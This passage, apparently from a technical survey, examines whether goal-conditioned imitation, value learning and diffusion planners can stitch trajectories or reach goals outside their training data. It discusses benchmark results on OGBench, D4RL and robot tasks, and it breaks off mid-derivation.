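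Another weakness is that the augmentation can create examples with needless detours, and nothing in the procedure removes them. Suppose the building's records also held a walk from the north room through the hall to the east room. The augmentation could then turn "in the hall, go north to reach the north room" into "in the hall, go north to reach the east room". A walker who went north would eventually reach the east room, but it is right next to the hall.

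### The claim that imitation does join trajectories

Zang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sub-Optimal Trajectory Stitching*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that goal-conditioned imitation is good at joining trajectories because it can generalise to unknown goals.

Their evidence starts with two small tests in which a point moves around a wall. In the easy test, as in the five-state example, some recorded walks go right from the start but miss the goal, while others start elsewhere, pass through a spot the first walks also visit, and reach the goal. Policies conditioned on a score and policies conditioned on a goal both did well. But every recorded walk from the start went right, so a policy could ignore its command there and still succeed, as the three lucky Decision Transformers did.

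The hard test is more informative because it adds many walks that go up from the start, away from the useful crossing, much as the storeroom walk leads away from the hall. A policy then has to choose between two recorded actions. The score-conditioned policy usually went up, because both kinds of walk from the start had equally bad scores and up was the more common action. The goal-conditioned policy did better. Zang and colleagues' explanation is that the two kinds of walk end in different places, and that networks generalise better between places than between scores.

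Imitation can sometimes succeed on a new pair, plausibly because a network given an unfamiliar goal tends to act as it would for a similar goal it has seen. In the six-room building, a policy in the west room that treats the east room like the north room will go into the hall, and from there it has a recorded example to follow. If it treats the east room like the storeroom, it will go south and fail. The training objective does not favour either behaviour. Similarly, *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) attributes the failures of cloning to the network's *inductive biases*, its built-in tendencies to learn some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

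On the theory, Zang and colleagues actually agree with Ghugare and colleagues. They derive an upper limit on how far an imitating policy can fall short of an expert on the test goals. Leaving out a constant factor, it is the sum of four terms:

$$\text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log 2|\Pi| + \log(1/\delta)}{2m}} + \text{expert gap} + \sum_{(s,g)} \left|P_{\text{test}}(s,g) - P_{\text{train}}(s,g)\right|$$

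Here *m* is the number of training examples, |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, δ is the chance that the limit doesn't hold, and the expert gap is the difference between the behaviour being imitated and the expert's. More data shrinks the square root but not the final sum, which measures how much the test pairs differ from the training pairs and is large whenever a test uses pairs that never occurred in training.

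Papers disagree about whether D4RL's ant mazes test stitching, the joining of parts of separate trajectories. Zang and colleagues treat them as such a test and state that the training set lacks the start-goal pairs used in testing. Ghugare and colleagues examined the data and found most of those pairs in it, and Park and colleagues also say that the original mazes don't challenge stitching. Plain RvS's average of 53.5 per cent on those mazes therefore can't show that imitation joins trajectories.

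Zang and colleagues' improved method averages 82.7 per cent on the same mazes, but it relies on more than imitation. A separate network, trained with values from temporal-difference learning, generates a new goal at every step, and performance dropped sharply when they removed the value-based weighting from that network. With the settings that worked best, most of the policy's training goals were the next state. The policy therefore mostly needs to take one familiar step at a time, while the other network determines where those steps lead.

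The part of the claim that still holds is that goal-conditioned imitation sometimes handles a new start-goal pair when similar goals require the same first move. This is consistent with low scores in mazes where starts and goals lie in different regions, because similar goals there often require different moves.

### Longer trips in OGBench

The mazes in OGBench, the benchmark by Park and colleagues, require many more joins. In its "stitch" datasets, no training trajectory covers more than four blocks of the maze. Luo and colleagues report that the test trips run up to 30 blocks, and Park and colleagues say a policy may have to join up to eight trajectories. Each maze has five test pairs of start and goal.

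Plain goal-conditioned cloning reached the goal in 45 per cent of attempts in the medium ant maze, 3 per cent in the large one and none in the giant one. It would be natural to read this as success fading as the number of joins grows. But Park and colleagues also trained the same method on long trajectories from the same mazes, and the comparison is less tidy:

| Agent | Maze | Success after training on long paths | Success after training on short paths |
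|---|---|---|---|
| ball | medium | 9% | 23% |
| ball | large | 29% | 7% |
| ball | giant | 1% | 0% |
| ant | medium | 29% | 45% |
| ant | large | 24% | 3% |
| ant | giant | 0% | 0% |
| humanoid | medium | 8% | 29% |
| humanoid | large | 1% | 6% |
| humanoid | giant | 0% | 0% |

In the large maze, the ball and the ant do much worse when trained on short paths, as expected if missing start-goal pairs are the obstacle. In the giant maze, cloning fails with either dataset, so its score of zero there is weak evidence about recombination. But in the medium maze, all three agents do better with short paths, possibly because the long trajectories wander between random destinations and hindsight relabelling turns many roundabout routes into demonstrations. The short paths mostly go straight to a nearby goal.

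The 45 per cent also shows that cloning can handle some new pairs. Park and colleagues saw something similar in robot-arm tasks that require several actions in a row. Policies usually did better when their training goals came only from the same trajectory, even though the tests required joining trajectories. They call this ability "seemingly 'magical'" and find it unsatisfying to rely on. However, most of the successes in those tasks came from methods that also learn values. Plain cloning succeeded 5 per cent of the time in a scene with a drawer, a window and a cube, and 2 per cent or less in button puzzles.

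Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, provide a cleaner comparison. They first fixed a flaw in the short-path data, where recording had continued after the agent reached the goal and captured many steps of idling there. A more expressive cloned policy trained on the new data succeeded 55 per cent of the time in the medium ball maze, 26 per cent in the large one and never in the giant one. It averaged 31 per cent over four mazes, including one with random teleporters.

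Lawson and colleagues then compared ways of adding goals to the training examples. The grouping method of Ghugare and colleagues, which makes only one join per example, raised average success to 50 per cent. Lawson and colleagues replaced it with a network that generates states the agent could reach later by switching between the recorded behaviours any number of times. Using those states as goals raised average success to 79 per cent, and success in the giant maze from 0 to 54 per cent.

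A control shows that the choice of added goals mattered, not just their number. A generating network trained only on states from later in the same trajectory produced many new goals but no new joins, and the average rose only to 37 per cent.

The same pattern appeared with a simulated robot arm that moves cubes and presses buttons. A cloned policy solved 44 per cent of multi-step tasks when trained on long recordings containing many actions, but only 13 per cent when each recording contained a single action. Adding generated goals to the single-action training raised its success rate to 52 per cent. The policy still learns by imitation, but the ability to join actions from separate recordings comes from the network that generates the goals, which uses temporal-difference learning.

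## Do value learning, larger networks or better representations help policies recombine experience?

The goal generator that did best in the short-path mazes relied on temporal-difference learning. This fits the usual view that such learning, unlike imitation, recombines experience. Ghugare and colleagues describe temporal-difference methods as considering every way of joining the recorded trajectories and choosing the best. Taken literally, this description requires trajectories to share a state, as two of the building's walks share the hall.

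Realistic trajectories, like those of a rolling ball, rarely pass through exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that value can then pass from one trajectory to another only if the network gives similar values to similar states. This is ordinary generalisation by a network, so recombining trajectories might also work without temporal-difference learning.

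To find out, they compared temporal-difference methods with *Monte Carlo* methods, which learn the value of an action from what happened in the rest of the same trajectory. In the building, no recorded trajectory goes from the west room to the east room, so a Monte Carlo method can't connect the two rooms through the hall as temporal-difference learning does.

### Moving boxes on a grid

The test environment is a square grid on which an agent carries boxes to target cells. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a box or put one down. The grid has no walls and the agent can undo any move, so it never gets stuck. Three boxes on a four-by-four grid have 560 possible arrangements, and eight boxes on a five-by-five grid have over a million.

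Every method in the comparison trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each action for a given state and goal. The program picks actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely, and uses no separate policy.

In the *Quarters* setting, the boxes start in one quarter of the board, and the agent learns to move them to an adjacent quarter. The test is to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. This is exact stitching because the agent can join two familiar transfers at an arrangement of boxes that occurs in both. With one box, the temporal-difference method DQN was almost perfect on the diagonal task, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse there than on their training tasks. This fits the usual view, but DQN got worse with each added box and never succeeded with four.

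The failures often began when the agent dropped a box too early. Suppose the boxes must go from the top left to the bottom right by way of the top right. The safe solution is to gather all of them in the top right before moving any further. If the agent carries one box to the bottom right while the others are still in the top left, the boxes occupy diagonally opposite quarters. That arrangement never occurred in training, so the critic's values for it are unreliable. This can't happen with a single box.

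Bortkiewicz and colleagues call such a test *open*, meaning that efficient solutions are likely to pass through states outside the training support. In a *closed* test, every solution can stay within the training support. An open test measures both the ability to join familiar behaviours and the ability to cope with unfamiliar states. DQN's score of zero with four boxes may therefore be due more to the unfamiliar arrangements than to a failure to join two transfers. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the task as very difficult for reinforcement learning.

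In the closed *Few-to-Many* setting, some boxes already sit on their targets during training and the agent moves the rest. In the test, it has to move all of them. Every arrangement of boxes appears in training, and only its pairing with the goal is new. This is generalised stitching, because no two training trajectories share a waypoint where they could be joined to solve the test task.

When training required moving two of three boxes, almost every method, including Monte Carlo methods, did nearly as well on the test as in training. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which probably explored too little. In a four-box version, a Monte Carlo method called *contrastive reinforcement learning* still did well after training on only three moves. This method learns to distinguish states that came later in a trajectory from states taken from elsewhere.

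Temporal-difference learning therefore isn't necessary for success on this test. But the test requires less recombination than it seems to. Once the agent has placed one of the three boxes, the rest is a training task, so the pairing is unfamiliar only until then. A general rule like "carry a misplaced box to an empty target" would be enough. The gap between training and test success also grew when the training tasks had fewer boxes left to move, which made the unfamiliar part of the test longer.

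Test success also rose for both kinds of method when Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged the critic from two hidden layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024 units. They conclude that critic size matters more than the choice between temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning. However, they tried the larger critic only in the Few-to-Many setting, where that choice had mattered least, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger critic would help with diagonal transfers.

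### Why size helped a critic but not a Decision Transformer

Adding layers did not help the Decision Transformer in Ghugare and colleagues' maze experiments. Both findings can be right, because the experiments differ in at least three ways.

One difference is that the box-moving agents collected their own data, over 500 million steps, and acted partly at random. If a critic overrated an action, the agent would try it and the critic could learn from the result. The Decision Transformer learned from at most ten million recorded steps, taken by collectors that never left their own regions, and it could not try actions to find its mistakes.

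The networks also learn different things. An imitating network only has to reproduce recorded actions, and in the five-state example a rule that ignored the goal did this perfectly. Adding layers doesn't make training favour a better rule. A critic has to estimate how useful each action is for reaching many goals, including goals from other trajectories, which plausibly gives a larger network more to learn about how states are connected. But this still falls short of flexible pursuit, because a critic's values summarise past experience. If someone locks the hall's east door, "go east" keeps its high value unless training included locked doors.

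The third difference is how long the test stays unfamiliar. In the ball mazes, the pairing of position and goal stays new until the ball enters the goal's region, which may take most of the trip. In the box task, the pairing stays new only until the agent places enough boxes. Training covered every part of the ball mazes, so unfamiliar positions don't explain the Decision Transformer's failures there. Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most.

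### From near goals to far ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether a policy trained only on nearby goals can reach distant ones. They call this *horizon generalisation* and link it to *planning invariance*. A policy has this property if it takes the same action for a distant goal *g* as for a waypoint *w* on the best route there:

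$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi(a \mid s, w)$$

In the west room, such a policy treats "reach the east room" like "reach the hall", for which it has an example.

A policy can get this property by choosing actions that shorten a learned distance *d*, provided the distance obeys the triangle inequality:

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

A distance that satisfies the triangle inequality but may differ between the outward and return trips is a *quasimetric*. Some networks satisfy this inequality by construction.

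The proof that this is enough repeatedly doubles the distance over which the policy is optimal. Suppose the policy acts optimally for every goal within distance *c* of every state. A goal up to 2*c* away has a waypoint within *c* of the start, and the policy acts toward the goal as it would toward the waypoint, so it is optimal up to 2*c*. Repeating the argument extends this to 4*c*, 8*c* and so on. The proof applies only if the policy succeeds on all nearby goals from all starting points, and it covers new pairs of familiar states but not new states.

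Real networks lose some accuracy each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues measured the fraction of success that remains after one doubling. On a simple navigation task, it was about 0.5 for critics that use the straight-line distance between encoded states and about 0.8 for a critic built to satisfy the triangle inequality. If those fractions stay constant, the first kind keeps about 13 per cent of its success at eight times the original distance, and the second keeps about 51 per cent. Myers and colleagues also trained simulated ants on goals at most 10 metres away. Some methods had some success beyond that distance, but none generalised perfectly.

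The critic that scored 0.8 learned without temporal differences. It recombines experience in its value estimate, because the network's architecture forces its distance estimates for short and long trips to be consistent. In the box-moving grid, however, the same type of network did worse than ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect that letting distances differ by direction added needless complexity there, since every trip on the grid is as long as its reverse.

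### Predicting later states

An imitating policy has no distance estimate, but its *encoder*, the part of the network that turns states and goals into lists of numbers, can do a similar job. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* adds a second training objective to goal-conditioned cloning. From the encoding of the current state and the action, the network also has to predict the encoding of a later state in the same trajectory. Leaving out a matching backward prediction, the total to minimise is

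$$\text{imitation error} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{k}\left[f\big(\psi(\phi(s_t), a_t),\ \phi(s_{t+k})\big)\right]$$

φ is the encoder, ψ makes the prediction, *f* measures its error, and α sets the weight of the new objective. The number of steps ahead, *k*, is random, usually small but occasionally large.

In the building, the north walk trains the west room's encoding to predict the hall's, and the east walk trains the hall's encoding to predict the east room's. Both walks use the same encoding of the hall, so the encodings of the west and east rooms become related even though no walk connected the rooms. If the east room's encoding ends up close to the hall's, a policy told to reach the east room will set off toward the hall. The representation therefore combines the two walks without any new training goals. Giving every state the same encoding would make prediction trivial, but the imitation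 objective prevents this because the policy must distinguish states that need different actions.

The researchers compared this with other additions to cloning on OGBench. The table gives average success rates.

| Addition to cloning | Five tasks without images | Three tasks with images |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21% | 34% |
| predict only the next state | 23% | 32% |
| contrastive objective | 26% | 28% |
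| temporal-difference objective | 32% | 31% |
| predict states many steps ahead | 33% | 37% |

Looking further than one step ahead accounts for most of the gain. The contrastive objective may do worse because it pushes apart the encodings of states from different trajectories, including states that an agent could travel between. With images, the improvement over plain cloning is only three points. The results also slightly overstate the benefit of the additions, because the researchers tried four values of α in each environment and reported the best, while plain cloning has no such setting. In the giant maze, every method failed on the most distant goals, though the self-predictive policy's success fell most slowly with distance.

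### Commanding the best attainable value

*Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives the imitating policy an extra input, *Q*, which is the probability that an action leads to the goal. A generative model estimates *Q* for the recorded action in each training example. The policy learns which actions go with high and low values of *Q*, much as a Decision Transformer does with scores. At run time, a further output predicts the highest *Q* attainable from the current state, and the policy receives this prediction as part of its command.

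To predict the highest value instead of the average, they use a lopsided error called *expectile regression*:

$$\left|m - \mathbb{1}(\Delta Q < 0)\right| \Delta Q^2$$

ΔQ is the estimated value minus the prediction, and 𝟙 is one when the prediction is too high and zero otherwise. With *m* set to 0.9, the loss penalizes an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. If the recorded actions in some state have values of 0 and 0.5 equally often, ordinary regression predicts 0.25 and this version predicts 0.45. The prediction never exceeds the highest value in the data.

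Their illustration matches the trip from the west room to the east room. They put the probability of reaching the goal at one half after the move into the hall and at zero after the other move. But one half is the probability for a cloned policy that is not given a goal. Counting within the recorded walks gives zero for both moves. Any recombination has to happen in the value estimate, where the generative model must give some probability to a goal that the trajectory never reached, and the training objective doesn't ensure that it will.

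The method seems to recombine experience in practice. In the ball mazes that Ghugare and colleagues built to exclude the test pairs, it beat goal augmentation in every maze. The plotted paths of the augmented Decision Transformer often crossed walls, as expected when states are grouped by straight-line distance. When Lei and colleagues used the method without explicit goals on D4RL's six ant mazes, it averaged 52.7, compared with 21.1 for the Decision Transformer and 72.0 for IQL, a temporal-difference method. Those mazes are a weaker test of joining, for the reasons Ghugare and colleagues found. *QHyer* (2026) uses the same approach with a different estimator and shows an example in which its ant crosses a D4RL maze that the Decision Transformer fails to cross.

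### Imagining goals from the pooled behaviour

The goal generator that Lawson and colleagues used is a *geometric horizon model*. Given a state and an action, it produces one state that the agent might reach later, without producing the steps between. If *M* is the distribution of these later states and *P* the distribution of the next state, then

$$M(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[M(\cdot \mid s',a')\right]$$

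The generated state is the next state with probability 1 − γ. Otherwise, the model generates it from that next state. In the building, going east from the west room leads to the hall, and the records continue from the hall in two directions. The model therefore sometimes generates the east room as a later state, which supplies the missing pair. Repeating the step can join more records.

Errors also accumulate when a model learns from its own output. A version that did so after every step averaged only 45 per cent in the ball mazes, against 79 per cent for the full version. The full version follows the real trajectory for a random number of steps before using its own output, so it can look about 500 steps ahead.

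The new pairs are added to the training data, but a method related to value learning produces them. Lawson and colleagues prove that, with a perfect model and only generated goals, training would amount to imitating the pooled behaviour with each action weighted by its value for the goal. This improves on the recorded behaviour once, whereas Q-learning does so repeatedly. The policy can therefore still favour a common action over a rarer, better one.

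On the same ball mazes, the best policy trained directly by value learning averaged 58 per cent. It used quasimetric reinforcement learning, whose distances obey the triangle inequality. It matched the result with imagined goals in the giant maze, at 54 per cent, but reached only 2 per cent in the maze with random teleporters, compared with 66 per cent with imagined goals. The ranking changed when policies used camera images. Over two ant mazes, imagined goals raised cloning from 29 to 56 per cent, which was no better than contrastive reinforcement learning and below HIQL's 69 per cent. HIQL uses a learned value function to choose subgoals and then the actions that reach them.

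HIQL also leads on other stitching tasks, but researchers disagree about why. *MSPR* (2026) credits HIQL's subgoals, reporting that it averaged 87 per cent on tasks without images, against 61 per cent for the best method without subgoals. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits temporal-difference values. The planner it proposes also uses subgoals but loses to HIQL in some ant and humanoid mazes, so subgoals alone can't explain HIQL's lead there. Value learning lost to cloning, however, on robot-arm tasks learned from recordings of single actions, where HIQL averaged 2 per cent and cloning with imagined goals averaged 52 per cent.

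## Can a policy reach goals outside the range it was trained on?

The stitching tests used goals that occurred in the data, but never paired with the starting points used in the tests. Reaching a goal that no trajectory reached is a different problem, and its difficulty depends on where the goal lies. *Interpolation* means reaching a goal between trained goals, and *extrapolation* means reaching one beyond them.

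Suppose a robot's records contain runs at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, which took 10, 20 and 40 units of motor power. The true rule is that each extra metre per second doubles the power. A command for 2.5 metres per second calls for about 28 units, and a policy that averages the two neighbouring settings gives 30, which is close. A command for 4 metres per second calls for 80 units, and here reasonable ways of filling the gap disagree widely:

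| What the policy does | Power at 4 m/s |
|---|---|
| falls back on the average of all recorded settings | 23 |
| copies the nearest recorded speed | 40 |
| continues the straight line through the last two settings | 60 |
| doubles the power for each extra metre per second | 80 |

The last three rules all match the recordings exactly, so the imitation objective doesn't favour the correct one.

### Why a network may repeat the nearest behaviour

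A network's output for a target outside the training range depends partly on the functions it is built from. Some networks use the tanh function, which flattens large values, turning 3 into 0.995 and 4 into 0.999. If the target speed passes through tanh, the later layers receive almost the same input for 3 and 4 metres per second, and the robot runs at 3. Networks made of straight segments continue in a straight line past their last bend. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often approach a constant as inputs move further from the training data. This constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without any input, which in the example is the average setting.

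Engineers who know what rule holds outside the training range can build it into the model. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. A linear model extends a linear relationship, a convolutional network can recognise a familiar pattern in a new part of an image, and a network with rotation built in can handle objects in new orientations. Without such a rule, a network's predictions outside the training range can be arbitrarily bad.

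### Early tests with new directions and positions

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of extrapolation in *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization*. Their model, Prompt-DT, is a Decision Transformer that also receives a *prompt*, a few steps from a demonstration of the new task. Most of their tests required only interpolation. For example, they trained a simulated cheetah to run at 35 target speeds between 0 and 3, then tested it on five other speeds in the same range.

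"Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization" studied extrapolation by training a simulated ant to run in eight directions and testing it in three others, two at angles below the smallest trained angle and one at an angle above the largest. Prompt-DT earned more reward than the methods without prompts, though its results varied widely. A version that received the prompt but no target score did best.

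This is weak evidence that the policy extended a rule. The prompt contained an expert's actions in the new direction, so the policy didn't have to infer how to run that way from the direction alone. Directions also wrap around, so an angle above the largest trained one may still lie between two trained directions.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, gave their policies no demonstration of the new task. They started with a point moving on a plane, where the best policy moves toward the goal by at most one unit along each axis at each step. The training trajectories and goals lay mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the test goals covered all of that circle and another of radius 20.

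Cloning generalised well from clean expert data, so an ordinary network can sometimes extend a simple rule. With noisy data, cloning learned the noise and failed. A *pessimistic* method, which learns values but deliberately underestimates actions unlike the recorded ones, stayed in the upper half when trained on clean expert data. Pessimism protects a policy from overrated actions but also discourages the unfamiliar actions that a new goal may require. The most consistent method was *weighted imitation*, which gives more weight to recorded actions with higher estimated value.

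They then built a benchmark of robot tasks. In one task, the training data show an arm pushing an object around the right side of a table, and the tests put the goal, the object or both on the left. Their own weighted imitation method, GOAT, did best overall. The results table gives average success rates, using the better of GOAT's two versions.

| Method | 9 tasks within the trained range | 17 tasks outside it |
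|---|---|---|
| cloning with the original goals | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| imitation with hindsight relabelling | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| pessimistic value learning | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| GOAT | 91.2% | 70.9% |

GOAT kept 78 per cent of its success on tasks outside the training range, while relabelled imitation kept 46 per cent. The largest gain outside the range, 24.3 points, came from giving more weight to actions that turned out better than expected. Much of the policy's difficulty with new goals therefore came from imitating poor actions, which also hurt it on familiar goals. Four of the 17 tasks outside the range don't test new goals, because they combine a trained goal area with a new starting area for the object.

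Sliding an object to a target further away than any in the data was much harder. GOAT's success rate fell from 77 to 25 per cent, and that of relabelled imitation fell from 28 per cent to zero. The task resembles Srivastava and colleagues' example of hitting a ball harder.

Yang and colleagues also derived a bound on the policy's shortfall, with the same four terms as Zang and colleagues' bound. To shrink the term for the mismatch between training and test goals, they gave more weight to rare state-goal pairs, which added 4.5 points. Weighting only changes how much each recorded pair counts, so it can't supply goals missing from the data. Extrapolation still depends on how the network extends what it has learned.

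### The Bilinear Flow Policy

*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, October 2026) presents a robot policy that learns how to extend its behaviour by comparing demonstrations. It builds on Netanyahu and colleagues' *bilinear transduction*, which describes a new goal as a training example, called the *anchor*, plus a difference. For example, a speed of 4 metres per second is an anchor of 3 plus a difference of 1. The robot's recorded speeds include 3 and pairs that differ by 1, so only the combination is new.

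| | Anchor 2 m/s | Anchor 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Difference 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Difference +1 | 40 | ? |

Suppose the power is always one number that depends on the anchor multiplied by another that depends on the difference. Then the bottom row must be twice the top row, and the missing entry is 80. Many relationships need more than one such product, so the method adds up *r* of them:

$$h(a+\delta) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} f_j(\delta)\, g_j(a)$$

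Here *h* is the output, *a* is the anchor, δ is the difference, and networks learn the functions *f* and *g*. The central assumption is that a small number of products describes how behaviour changes with the goal, both inside and outside the trained range. The difference must also be within the range covered in training. The recorded speeds are at most 2 apart, so this method can reach 5 metres per second from an anchor of 3, but a command for 6 would need a difference outside that range.

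Earlier robot versions used simple coordinates and produced one action per situation. This causes trouble when several actions are right. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average runs into it. Jung and colleagues therefore combined the formula with *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion that gradually moves random noise toward an action. The sum of products gives the direction and speed of each move. To act, the policy:

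1. converts the camera images into numbers with a pretrained network, and adds the arm's position and the goal
2. finds a demonstration whose goal differs from the new goal by an amount similar to differences between training goals
3. chooses an anchor moment from a similar phase of that demonstration, such as reaching or lifting, using a learned score
4. generates the next movements from the anchor and the difference

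They tested it on five simulated tasks in seven settings. In the pushing task, the goals in all 200 demonstrations lay within 30 cm of a centre line on one side, and the new goals lay within 30 cm of it on the other. In each setting, they trained every method three times and tested each trained policy from 100 starts with familiar goals and 100 with new ones. The table gives average success rates with camera images.

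| Policy | How it extends behaviour to new goals | Familiar goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary flow policy | no built-in rule | 91% | 30% |
| equivariant policy | geometric rule chosen by engineers | 96% | 42% |
| bilinear transduction | learned rule, one action per situation | 96% | 58% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | learned rule, several possible actions | 97% | 79% |

The policies did about equally well on familiar goals, so the large differences on new goals come mainly from how well they generalise. Using a more expressive network did not make up for the lack of a rule. Replacing a simple network with a transformer raised the Bilinear Flow Policy's success on new goals from 59 to 69 per cent, but lowered the ordinary flow policy's from 30 to 20 per cent. The engineers' geometric rule was also sensitive to the choice of symmetry. On one task, a different choice cut success from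 26 to 6 per cent.

The gains were smaller on a real robot arm. One task was to put a mug on a plate outside the area used in training, and the other was to insert a pipette into a test tube in one of 22 rack holes not used in training. The Bilinear Flow Policy succeeded on 51 per cent of mug attempts and 50 per cent of pipette attempts, compared with 45 and 34 per cent for bilinear transduction and 18 per cent on both tasks for the ordinary flow policy. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and the six-point lead over bilinear transduction on the mug task is within the margin of error.

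Given an unfamiliar goal, the ordinary flow policy often failed to grasp the mug, even though the mug was where it had been in training. The new goal had disrupted a part of the task that didn't depend on it. These failures don't look like replay, because a replaying policy would pick up the mug and carry it to an old plate position.

The Bilinear Flow Policy's successes rule out exact replay, since the robot had to reach places that no demonstration reached. But they don't show that the policy can pursue a goal flexibly, because a program that shifts a recorded movement by the difference between two goals could pass many of the same tests, even though it would push a cube straight into a new obstacle.

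The assumption should fail when a new goal needs a different kind of behaviour. If the robot has to switch from walking to running at 4 metres per second, a rule learned from walking will give the wrong power. The assumption should also fail for distant goals, which the simulated tests largely avoided. In every setting, the new goals were close enough to reach by adding the difference between two training goals to a training goal. On the real mug task, the policy failed more often when the plate was further from the training area. The policy also needs goals that can be subtracted from each other, such as positions, so Jung and colleagues leave goals given as images or words to future work.

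They prove that, if their assumptions hold, the error at new goals is at most a constant times the training error. The constant includes the factor

$$\kappa^2\left(1 + \frac{64M^4}{\sigma^4}\right)$$

where κ is at least 1 and grows as training covers the test cases less well, *M* limits the size of the output, and σ measures how much the learned features vary. The definitions imply that *M*² is at least *r*σ². With the 32 products used in the main simulations, the factor is therefore at least 65,537, so the theorem allows errors far too large to explain the success rates.

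The theory suggested a useful check, which is to predict a policy's error on new goals from its error on held-out demonstrations of familiar goals. Among versions of the Bilinear Flow Policy trained for the same task, those with low error on familiar goals also tended to have low error on new ones. The check was not reliable for the ordinary flow policy.

### A goal missing from the data

A policy can also fail because its network has no usable representation of the goal. Li, Fei and colleagues found a clear case in *Dueling World Models* (August 2026). Their agent moved through four rooms on a 13-by-13 grid. It was a planner that searched with a world model, like those Jia and colleagues tested, rather than an imitation policy.

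Recording stopped whenever the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded moves started there. The encoder therefore never learned to represent the agent at the goal properly. When Li and colleagues decoded the agent's position from the encodings, the error was about 0.005 cells everywhere except on the goal, where it was 10.5 cells. No imagined plan could end at the goal, and the planning success rate was 0.00. The usual prediction measures looked perfect because they covered only states in the data.

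They then let the agent walk through the goal while collecting data. After training on the new data, both versions of the model had a success rate of 1.00 in every training run, while the prediction measures stayed the same. The original score of zero therefore wasn't evidence that the planner couldn't pursue a goal.

The same caution applies to outcome-conditioned policies, which also rely on a network to encode the commanded goal. If a policy fails on a new goal, researchers should check whether they can recover the goal from the network's encoding before concluding that the policy only replays its training data. The failed mug grasps might have a similar cause, though Jung and colleagues didn't test this.

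Li and colleagues also report a simulated reaching task in which their planner never met the strictest distance targets, even though the goal occurred in the data. The planner often steered toward the goal at first, coming within about 0.15 units, and then drifted 1 to 5 units away. This suggests that its predictions were inaccurate over longer plans, which adding the goal state to the data wouldn't fix.

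## Can diffusion planners satisfy several conditions at once that were never combined in training?

A command can combine familiar conditions in a new way. For example, it might require passing through the north room and ending in the east room when no recorded walk did both. An ordinary goal-conditioned policy would have to process both conditions as a single unfamiliar input. With a diffusion planner, a program can instead apply each condition separately and combine their effects while generating the plan.

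### Removing noise from a whole trajectory

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced this approach with a model called *Diffuser*. It treats a trajectory as a grid of numbers, with one column for each time step. During training, a program adds a random amount of noise to a recorded trajectory, and the network learns to predict that noise by minimising

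$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau_k, k)\|^2\right]$$

Here ε is the added noise, τ with the subscript *k* is the trajectory after *k* steps of noise, and ε with the subscript θ is the network's prediction.

To make a plan, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, usually mixes in some fresh noise, and repeats, often 100 times. It refines all moments of the plan together, so the goal at the end can influence the first move. A single step adjusts each moment only to fit its neighbours, but over many steps these local adjustments can make the whole plan coherent.

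Without any conditions, the planner generates trajectories similar to those in its training data. The simplest way to direct it is to fix the start and the goal. After each denoising step, the program overwrites the plan's first state with the real starting state and its last state with the goal, and the network fills in the rest. This technique is called *inpainting* in image editing.

*Gradient guidance* uses a second network that estimates the total reward of a noisy trajectory. At each denoising step, the program nudges the trajectory in the direction that raises the estimate fastest. If there are several rewards or penalties, it adds the nudges. Janner and colleagues combined two guides for a robot arm that stacks blocks, one favouring the commanded final arrangement and the other contact between the gripper and a block. When the command specified the order of the blocks, their planner,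 Diffuser, scored 45.6 out of 100, while two value-learning methods scored zero.

*Classifier-free guidance* needs no second network. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, used it in a planner called *Decision Diffuser*. Each training trajectory has a label *y*, such as its score or a constraint it satisfies, and the program hides the label a quarter of the time. The network therefore learns to predict noise both with the label and without it, which the formula writes as ∅. During planning, the program uses

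$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \omega\,\big(\epsilon(y) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

The difference in brackets is how much the condition changes the unconditional prediction. Setting ω above one amplifies this change, and Ajay and colleagues used values from 1.2 to 1.8. Decision Diffuser generates only states, and a separate network predicts the action that leads from each state to the next.

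### Multiplying probabilities and adding corrections

Suppose the user wants a trajectory τ that meets two conditions, *y*₁ and *y*₂. The rule for combining them assumes that the conditions are independent given the trajectory. In other words, once we know the trajectory, learning that one condition holds tells us nothing more about the other. This is automatically true if a complete trajectory settles whether each condition holds. Bayes' rule then gives

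$$p(\tau \mid y_1, y_2) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\,p(y_1 \mid \tau)\,p(y_2 \mid \tau) \;\propto\; \frac{p(\tau \mid y_1)\,p(\tau \mid y_2)}{p(\tau)}$$

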